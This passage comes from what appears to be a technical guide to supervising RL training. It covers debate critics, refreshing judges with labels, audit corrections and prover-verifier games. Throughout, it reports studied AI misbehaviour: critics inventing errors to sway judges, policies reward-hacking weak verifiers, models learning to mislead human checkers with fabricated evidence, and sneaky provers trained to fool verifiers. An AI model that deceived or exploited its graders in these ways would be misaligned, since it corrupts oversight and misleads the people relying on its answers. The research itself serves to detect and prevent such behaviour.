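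The word limit is a cruder solution, but it did work. All three limits kept the solver's accuracy stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. A subtle error in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain, so a developer who moves from contest problems to research reports would probably have to loosen the limit. Kenton and colleagues found no limit above 150 words that they could recommend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open problem for debate training.

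### Whether a dishonest critic matters

When training ends, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the critiques and rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that Bob doesn't have to be honest. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the best case available whether or not the client is guilty. A critic who attacks everything forces Alice to write solutions that convince the judge anyway, which should be easier when the solutions are correct.

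Some evidence supports them. Solver accuracy rose in the concurrent experiment even as the critic became less honest. In a separate run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Alice soon ignored her instructions because solving the problem earned more reward. Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate. The researchers call this a mild test because a model can abandon an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned.

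But they are also uneasy about Bob's behaviour. If developers must restrict him to stop him shouting, they may also stop him from raising real objections, and subtle errors would then get past the judge. False criticism also lowers the reward for honest work, so the critic has to expose a larger share of exploits to keep honesty worthwhile. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that, in its theoretical model of learning from debates, a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the learner ends up believing.

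Alice and Bob are the same model, so rewarding it for fabricating quotations as Bob might also make it less honest as Alice. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent judge hacking mainly because a model that gains reward from mistakes in supervision may become more willing to break rules in general. Their experiments measured Alice's accuracy but didn't test for deception, which they leave to future work. Giving the players separate parameters might prevent Bob's training from affecting Alice, but it would double the memory needed, and the critic would no longer improve automatically with the solver.

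The argument also depends on the players trying to beat each other. Two models that shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues would therefore start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do this.

### Whether the critic needs training

Most of these problems come from training the critic, so a developer might instead prompt an ordinary model to find faults, without ever training it for the job. Two groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether this is enough.

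Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the question in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. Sampling more answers puts more pressure on the judge, roughly as further training would. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge, a much weaker open model. The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

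On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. When the judge also read a critique, selection raised accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques, which stands in for training the critic, had no clear additional effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

A follow-up comment reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the harshest one helped very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

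Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because a better critique included a numerical counterexample. In one case, the solver had guessed a formula for the expected length of a random walk. In a weak critique, the critic tested several cases without finding an error, and the judge gave the solver a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger one, the critic tested a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row and has to visit both ends. The formula gives 6 steps, the critic said the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the critic had found a case where the formula fails, but its arithmetic was also wrong and the judge accepted it.

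Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that fixed critics worked no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice, but they describe the experiments in only one sentence.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

- Best-of-N sampling can select only from what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model over many steps, so the solver can learn a trick that works on every question and beats a critic that never adapts.
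- Arcadia Alignment's critic was far stronger than its judge from the start. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained began slightly below its judge at solving the problems.
- Arcadia Alignment had 50 critiques of every solution to draw on, while each solution that Kenton and colleagues used to train Alice received one critique.
- On two of Arcadia Alignment's three kinds of question, accuracy was already close to its ceiling once the judge had read a critique and a rebuttal, which left little room for a better critic to help.

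Both results could therefore be right. An untrained critic may be enough while the solver is under light pressure, but not once the solver has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment suggests this explanation. Testing it would require full training runs that compare a fixed critic with a trained one, using the same models and judge.

### Whether better debaters help the judge

The case for a critic assumes that the judge benefits as the debaters improve. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first good evidence for this. The debaters, who had a 150-word limit, could read a short story, while the judge could see only the quotations they chose. A language-model judge answered 76% of questions correctly when it heard two debaters on opposite sides, compared with 54% when it heard a single adviser assigned to argue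 for either the right or the wrong answer. Human judges scored 88% with two debaters and 78% with a single adviser. More persuasive debaters made the language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by selecting and revising their arguments, without training the models.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters on a similar task. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a single adviser brought no improvement. Training nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted from the story. Their success also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained against. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the advisers, who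 seemed to have learned tricks specific to one judge.

But rebutting the other side seemed to add little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a real debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches that the two sides had written without seeing each other's. Much of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. A critic of a mathematical solution has no hidden text to quote, so these results may not apply to such critics.

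Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solver. In three of five pairings of debaters with a judge, the critic made the judge more accurate than it was with only the solver's defence. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and its false negative rate hardly changed, so the critic mainly corrected false positives, which are the errors that solvers exploit.

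Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't benefit. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because they tested five pairings, they present the two conditions as a hypothesis.

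In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on math problems. The table compares a judge that reads only the solution, as the judge in the example run does, with one that also reads a single critique. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Solution and critique |
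|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
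| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Four pairings gained about 7 points or more, and the other four changed by little more than 2 points in either direction. Adding rebuttals didn't improve the verdicts much in any pairing that benefited from the critique. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results show how a critic affects the judge before either player has learned to exploit the judge. A commenter on the post objected that a critic that is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than an opponent, and that oversight needs tests with real opponents.

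A growing policy will tend to meet the condition about the critic's ability, because it can become increasingly more capable than a fixed judge. But its growth doesn't make the judge any more likely to check. Kenton and colleagues saw this problem when they trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

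A judge can also trust the critic too much. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny, and a critic in training could learn to exploit that.

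Before training, a developer can measure both conditions on the 500 labelled problems that the example run sets aside. The critic should classify the solver's answers more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge should still reject a fair share of the critic's false claims.

### What a critic costs in the example run

Suppose the developer adds a critic to the example run and trains it as Kenton and colleagues did. Each step still has 64 problems. On half of them, the policy writes eight solutions and one critique of each, and on the other half it writes one solution and eight critiques of it. The judge reads each of the resulting 512 debates eight times.

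| Over 1,000 steps | Solver alone | With a trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 512,000 | 288,000 |
| Solutions that train the solver | 512,000 | 256,000 |
| Critiques written | 0 | 512,000 |
| Judge readings | 4,096,000 | 4,096,000 |

The cost of running the judge stays close to $3,800, because a 100-word critique adds little to each reading. The policy writes 800,000 texts instead of 512,000, and the critiques can involve as much private reasoning as the solutions. The concurrent experiment, which also had 512 debates per step, gives a rough guide to the cost of the debaters. Its designers estimated about $2.50 a step, or $2,500 for 1,000 steps, but a larger model with longer reasoning would cost far more.

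Slower learning could cost more than the critiques. To train the solver on as many solutions as before, the run would need 2,000 steps, with 1,024,000 critiques and about $7,600 of judging. If cutting the learning rate to a quarter also made each step a quarter as useful, the run would need 8,000 steps and about $30,000 of judging. That estimate is probably too high, because progress rarely falls in exact proportion to the learning rate. Adding a rebuttal would leave only a third of each batch to train the solver's first answer, so a rebuttal is worth adding only if the judge is too weak to manage with a critique alone.

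A fixed critic would avoid most of this slowdown, because all 512,000 solutions could train the solver. The policy or another model would still have to write 512,000 critiques. Arcadia Alignment's follow-up suggests having the judge read eight different critiques once each instead of one critique eight times. The number of readings would stay the same, but the critic would have to write about 4.1 million critiques. Using eight critiques would reduce the effect of any single misleading one, but if the solver learned to get past the fixed critic, all eight would have the same weaknesses.

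## Refreshing the judge with new labels

A critic points out mistakes to the judge but doesn't change the judge. The developer can instead pause the run, find out which of the policy's current answers are right, and use those labels to correct the judge. This addresses a weakness of any fixed judge, whose makers tested it on answers the policy may no longer write.

### The steps of a refresh

1. Pause the run, either on a schedule or when a gap opens between the reward and an independent measure of correctness.
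2. Sample answers from the current policy on the kinds of problem it is training on.
3. Choose which answers to label.
4. Have someone who can establish the truth label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Set some labels aside for testing and retrain the judge on the rest. If the judge is another company's model and the developer can't retrain it, rewrite its instructions instead.
6. Test the new judge on the reserved answers and on labelled answers from earlier in the run. A judge that has learned to reject an exploit may also reject good answers that resemble it, or start accepting an older exploit again.
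7. Resume training, from the current policy or an earlier one.

In the example run, the developer does this at steps 200, 400, 600 and 800, with 2,000 labels each time.

### How companies have refreshed reward models

Most practical experience with refreshing a judge comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the judge is a reward model trained on people's preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a version they called iterated online RLHF. Their reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers because the training data contained few of them. They therefore collected comparisons of answers from their latest models, which supplied many more good answers, and retrained the reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on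 a fixed set of comparisons, but their ratings still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained successive reward models on them. Before each round of training, the team gathered new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training. Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the newest batches when training the policy directly on comparisons.

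Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report a longer series from Meta's social chatbots, with 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased user engagement over a baseline in week-long trials. This shows that repeated refreshing can work for a long time, but a company can measure engagement directly. A developer who wants correct answers has no such trial and depends on the labels.

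### Whether the gains last over several rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, using a reward model of seven billion parameters in place of human labellers and treating its score as true quality. In each round, a policy of 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps.

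In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, a policy that had moved equally far still scored well above that. The gains therefore lasted, but they shrank. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth however Wolf and colleagues arranged the process. They compared three choices:

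| Choice | Best result | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train the reward model on | All labels from every round | The newest labels alone, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Which reward model to use | No clear winner with small reward models | The newest one, an average of all scores and a merged model did about equally well |
| Where to restart the policy | The original starting model | Continuing from the last policy failed after it over-optimised in the second round |

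Keeping old labels costs little once they have been paid for, but restarting the policy costs more. If the developer of the example run goes back to the start after every refresh, reaching step 1,000 takes 3,000 steps in total, and judging costs about $11,400 instead of $3,800. As a compromise, the developer can start from a blend of the old and new policies. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, blended policies improved steadily over the rounds, but blending did not fix the policies that had over-optimised most.

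Another reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint is that a policy that has stopped hacking can quickly start again, as Beigi and colleagues' experiment with corrected tests showed. It may return to an old exploit if the refreshed judge is still vulnerable to something similar. If the developer can identify the last checkpoint before the hacking began, returning to it takes less retraining than a full restart.

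### Which answers to label, and how often

Random sampling is the simplest choice and gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rates, but it uses many labels on answers the judge already handles well. With the error rates given earlier for step 200, 2,000 random answers would include only 80 wrong ones that the judge accepts. Labelling 2,000 accepted answers instead would raise that to about 138. By step 800, when hacking is common, the figures would be 600 and about 780. Choosing which answers to label therefore matters most early on, when the developer still has time to prevent the damage.

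A developer can narrow the choice further to answers that scored well above the others for the same problem, because training reinforces those most. Labelling answers that several judges disagree on is also efficient, but it misses mistakes the judges share, which Zhou found to be common. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a related way to save effort, where a language model labels the whole dataset and people label only selected examples.

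None of these methods finds rare exploits reliably, because a sample of 2,000 answers may not contain any. Selective labelling also can't show how often the judge rejects good work, and those rejections reduce the reward for honesty. At least a small part of each batch should therefore be chosen at random.

The judge can also learn irrelevant patterns from the sample. If most wrong answers in it are long, the judge may learn to reject long answers. To discourage this, Nie and colleagues filtered their comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis. They also removed near-duplicate prompts and limited any one chatbot character to 3% of the conversations.

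*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) recommends large batches of labels and infrequent updates because updating a language model is expensive. Labelling also takes time. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 labels take 500 hours, which is more than a week of full-time work for ten people. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Refreshing the judge every 200 steps would therefore be too slow if each refresh fixed only one exploit. Each refresh has to make the judge better at recognising wrong answers in general.

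### When a refresh fails to remove the weakness

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can even strengthen the errors that the policy exploits. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, so the policy influences its future judge, but ordinary training ignores this influence. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In a simulation where they could calculate true quality, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept learning from correct labels. This was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Such a model can't be accurate everywhere, so correcting it on one set of answers may leave it wrong about the answers the policy tries next.

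Their remedy is to lower the reward for answers that the reward model overrates. Without labels, a developer can estimate which answers those are by comparing the last two versions of the reward model:

correction = new score − old score

If an answer's score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 when the judge was retrained, the old judge probably overrated the answer and the new one may still overrate it, so the correction lowers its reward further. Gauthier and colleagues tried a version of this on a one-billion-parameter language model. On 817 test questions, a separate model preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. When the correction used the preferences that counted as true in the experiment, the corrected policy won 440 to 256, so the estimated correction was a weak substitute for more labels.

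Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model on hacks they had already discovered, and found that this didn't prevent reward hacking. Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can then add one new penalty, and a third model applies the current penalties to every answer:

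reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Dynalize was tested on counselling conversations, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the policy's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 late in training. With Dynalize's penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.84 late in training. Without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" also grew from almost none to about 60%. It grew just as fast with Dynalize until a penalty specifically covered it.

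Dynalize needs no human labels, so it is much cheaper than a refresh. But it can only penalise habits that the second model recognises as bad. That may be enough for stock phrases and flattery, but a proof with one hidden mistake still needs someone who can find it.

### Why the training record isn't enough

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that a developer can't, in general, avoid paying for labels by studying the training logs more closely.

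They begin with the conditions for hacking to grow. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of answers that are right is p(1 − q). Reward rises while correctness falls when

p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, the reward rises by 10 points but the share of right answers falls from 54% to 49%.

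Hacking can also reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers. In one simulation, reward and correctness both rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness rose and then fell when the starting share was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

The logs can't show which of these is happening. Suppose the judge accepts 300 answers in one step. Whether all 300 are right or 100 are wrong, the judge's verdicts are the same, and so are the rewards, the updates and everything else in the logs. An alarm based only on those logs would go off equally often in either case. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also making right ones less likely.

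This is consistent with the experiments in which monitors found hacking by reading a policy's answers. Those monitors were language models with their own knowledge of what a good answer looks like, which the judge's verdicts don't contain. The proof means that a monitor can only be as good as that outside knowledge.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues' solution is to audit some of the accepted answers, meaning to find out whether each one is really right. Instead of retraining the judge, they use the audits to change how the policy learns from its verdicts. Each update has four steps:

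1. Calculate g, the change to the policy that would raise the reward fastest.
2. Audit some accepted answers and calculate h, the change that would make the wrong ones more likely.
3. Remove the part of h that points in the same direction as g or directly against it, leaving h′.
4. Change the policy in the direction g − λh′, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step gives projected audit correction its name. Without this step, training against the wrong answers could also suppress right ones that resemble them. Because h′ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't affect how fast the acceptance rate rises, so any probability it takes from accepted wrong answers goes to accepted right ones.

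Their theorem assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer and that audits cover every accepted wrong answer the policy produces. At any point in training when the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards those wrong answers, they become less likely and right answers become more likely. If the correction also keeps a minimum strength throughout, the wrong share of accepted answers has an upper limit. This limit falls over time to a level set by the remaining push towards wrong answers, and doubling the strength of the correction halves that level.

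Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 500-million-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were right when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were right when they audited a quarter.

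The small loss from auditing only a quarter is encouraging, but the task was well suited to partial auditing. The model had one exploit, copying the hint, which the researchers had taught it beforehand. The policy could therefore learn a lot about the other examples from any audited one. Moya and colleagues warn that incomplete audits and inaccurate labels can weaken the correction. Real judges also reject some right answers, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that overall correctness will rise.

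If the judge in the example run accepts 58% of 512,000 answers, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers still takes about 74,000 labels, nine times as many as the four refreshes need. Nobody has shown how well the method works with a few thousand labels.

### Answers that fool the labeller

Everything so far depends on the labels being correct. If an answer fools both the labeller and the judge, the refresh trains the judge to accept it.

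Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often this might happen. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The reward models for story answers had learned from human judgements, and the reward for programs imitated people's habit of running a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to check each story answer or ten minutes to check each program.

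| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved more of their answers. They checked at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests. Wrong answers about the stories had become more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the checkers wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples themselves could be misled in the same way.

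Labels like these would make a refresh useless. At step 800 of the example run, half of a 2,000-answer sample is wrong, and the judge accepts about 600 of those 1,000 wrong answers. Labellers who accept 65% of wrong answers would accept 650, so their labels would contain more false positives than the judge's verdicts.

However, a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original code and found that the policy usually saw only the beginning of each story, which left out the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Neither could tell right answers from wrong ones, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When the researchers supplied the full stories and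 used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. The hacking was also absent when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, but accuracy hardly improved.

They reran only the story task with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the study with people. Their results are a good reason not to treat Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of RLHF. But once a policy outgrows its judge, the developer has a judge that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The original experiment is still evidence of what people may face in a refresh, when they label answers from a policy trained against such a judge.

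### What the labels cost

Four refreshes of 2,000 labels each require 8,000 labels, or 2,000 hours of expert time at 15 minutes per label. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a correct three-minute judgement and $9 for a correct ten-minute one, which is $54 to $60 an hour. At those rates, the labels would cost $108,000 to $120,000, about 30 times the $3,800 cost of running the judge, and lawyers or doctors would charge more.

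The price depends mostly on how long an answer takes to check:

| Time to check one answer | Hours for 8,000 labels | Labels that 2,000 hours would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 400 | 40,000 |
| 15 minutes | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 hour | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 hours | 64,000 | 250 |

In the last row, the original budget allows about 62 labels per refresh. If half the answers are wrong, the false positive rate has to be estimated from those 31 wrong answers, and the estimate would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Sixty-two labels would also be very little data for retraining the judge.

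One person's label may not be enough, either. The correct answers for the story questions came from three to five people who read without a time limit. Having three experts spend 15 minutes on each answer would raise the example run's total to 6,000 hours.

These costs tend to rise as training goes on. A more capable policy can attempt harder problems, whose answers take longer to check. If it has learned to hide its mistakes, its answers to the old problems take longer to check too. The developer can spend more on each refresh or accept less reliable labels when the judge most needs correcting.

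## Training the judge together with the policy

Co-training trains the judge during the run, rather than pausing the run to refresh it. In its best-developed form, the prover-verifier game, developers also train a player to write the wrong answers that are most useful for training the judge. Rewarding this player for fooling the judge pushes it to search for rare exploits that a sample of ordinary answers would miss.

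### The alternating algorithm

Kirchner and colleagues used these steps on mathematics problems with known answers:

1. Sample solutions from the starting model and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
2. Train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it, with instructions to be helpful in half of its attempts and sneaky in the other half.
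4. Label the prover's new solutions and add them to the verifier's training data.
5. Return both models to their starting points and repeat from step 2.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. In theory, the verifier minimises

½ × average L(v, c) over helpful solutions + ½ × average L(v, c) over sneaky solutions

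where L measures error and is zero only when v equals c. The helpful prover maximises r(v, c) and the sneaky prover maximises r(v, 1 − c). Any solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score must earn more.

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues got better results from a reward that breaks the first of these conditions. It uses V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role:

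| | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Score above average | +V′ | −V′ |
| Score average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses 1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, and only 0.3 for a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.3. Under this reward, the prover therefore learns to be convincing before it learns to be correct.

### Freezing a verifier to test it

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything. The prover's messages may differ in some accidental way between true and false claims, and the verifier can learn to spot this difference, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". They therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by using an optimiser to adjust the messages directly to make them as convincing as possible.

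In their main test, each image was a grid of 10 by 10 pixels containing one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued for blue, and the verifier, which could see only part of the image, used the prover's message to decide where to look. With y as the true colour, the two players minimised

verifier: −log(probability it gives to y)

prover: −log(probability the verifier gives to blue)

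The frozen verifier recognised every blue plus. It rejected all false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped it accepted every false claim. (The tables label these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of zero. They make sense as specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the term in the captions.)

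This result shows that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not that it usually will. Anil and colleagues reported the best of four runs, using the checkpoint that performed best under attack, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

Their theory also describes two ways the game can fail. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since an informative message would help the verifier reject false claims. If both players choose at once, the verifier may ignore the prover, and then neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

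### Language models that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and about 100,000 extra school mathematics problems written by ChatGPT. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. To see whether the verifier became more robust, they trained new sneaky provers against each round's verifier, using three different rewards, and counted the steps before an attack worked.

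The number of steps generally rose from round to round, but the result depended on the verifier's size.

| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds |

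Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures. If their first explanation is right, co-training can work across a large capability gap but not an unlimited one, and a policy that keeps growing will eventually need a larger verifier.

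*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. In the test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. When the prover had been trained only to get right answers, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. They judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

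Sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the trend.

### The accuracy lost to checkability

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of roughly 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. They propose dividing the work between two models. A solver first learns to get correct answers without having to explain them clearly. A translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which sees the true answer,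 writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

Kim and Lee trained Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, with a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Letting it do so might have removed much of the accuracy loss without a translator.

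The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, so its proof may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer. This is acceptable if the proof can be judged on its own, but less useful to a developer who wants to know whether the solver's reasoning was honest.

### A verifier that asks questions

In both of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask follow-up questions. In theory, this extends what a limited verifier can check from problems in NP to problems in PSPACE, the same class Irving and colleagues reached with two debaters.

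Hammond and Adam-Day tested several such games on programs, half of which contained a small bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. After eight rounds of training, the games with questions improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers already knew from human-written solutions and test cases which of the verifier's training programs were correct.

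They point out the uncomfortable fact that training in all these games depends on making a powerful model better at misleading a weaker one. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the same weights play both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky training was affecting it.

### A critic whose claims a program can test

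*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to find a likely fault and leaves the verdict to an outside check. A generator writes a biography, for example, and the critic picks one fact that may be wrong. An automatic checker compares that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed. The generator maximises, and the critic minimises,

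average R(task, answer, criterion)

where R is 1 if the answer meets the criterion the critic chose. Unlike a critic trained against a fixed judge, this one gains nothing from shouting, because the checker considers only the claim.

With an eight-billion-parameter generator, *RLAC* raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% and called the checker 439,000 times, compared with 77,000 for *RLAC*. On programming problems, the critic proposes a test case and a computer runs it. *RLAC* used 192,000 test runs, while a method with a fixed set of tests used 7.86 million. But *RLAC* also trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, so the other method used less than four times as many runs per problem.

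The researchers also froze the critic to see whether it needed training. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator learned to avoid the frozen critic's habits. But the effect on the final programs was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the trained critic's generator solved 93.3% and the frozen critic's 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

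On biographies, training the critic involved a trade-off. In a test with a smaller model, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% against 81.7%), but the generator achieved this by writing less. It stated about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with about 22 when the critic was trained.

### A verifier that labels its own training data

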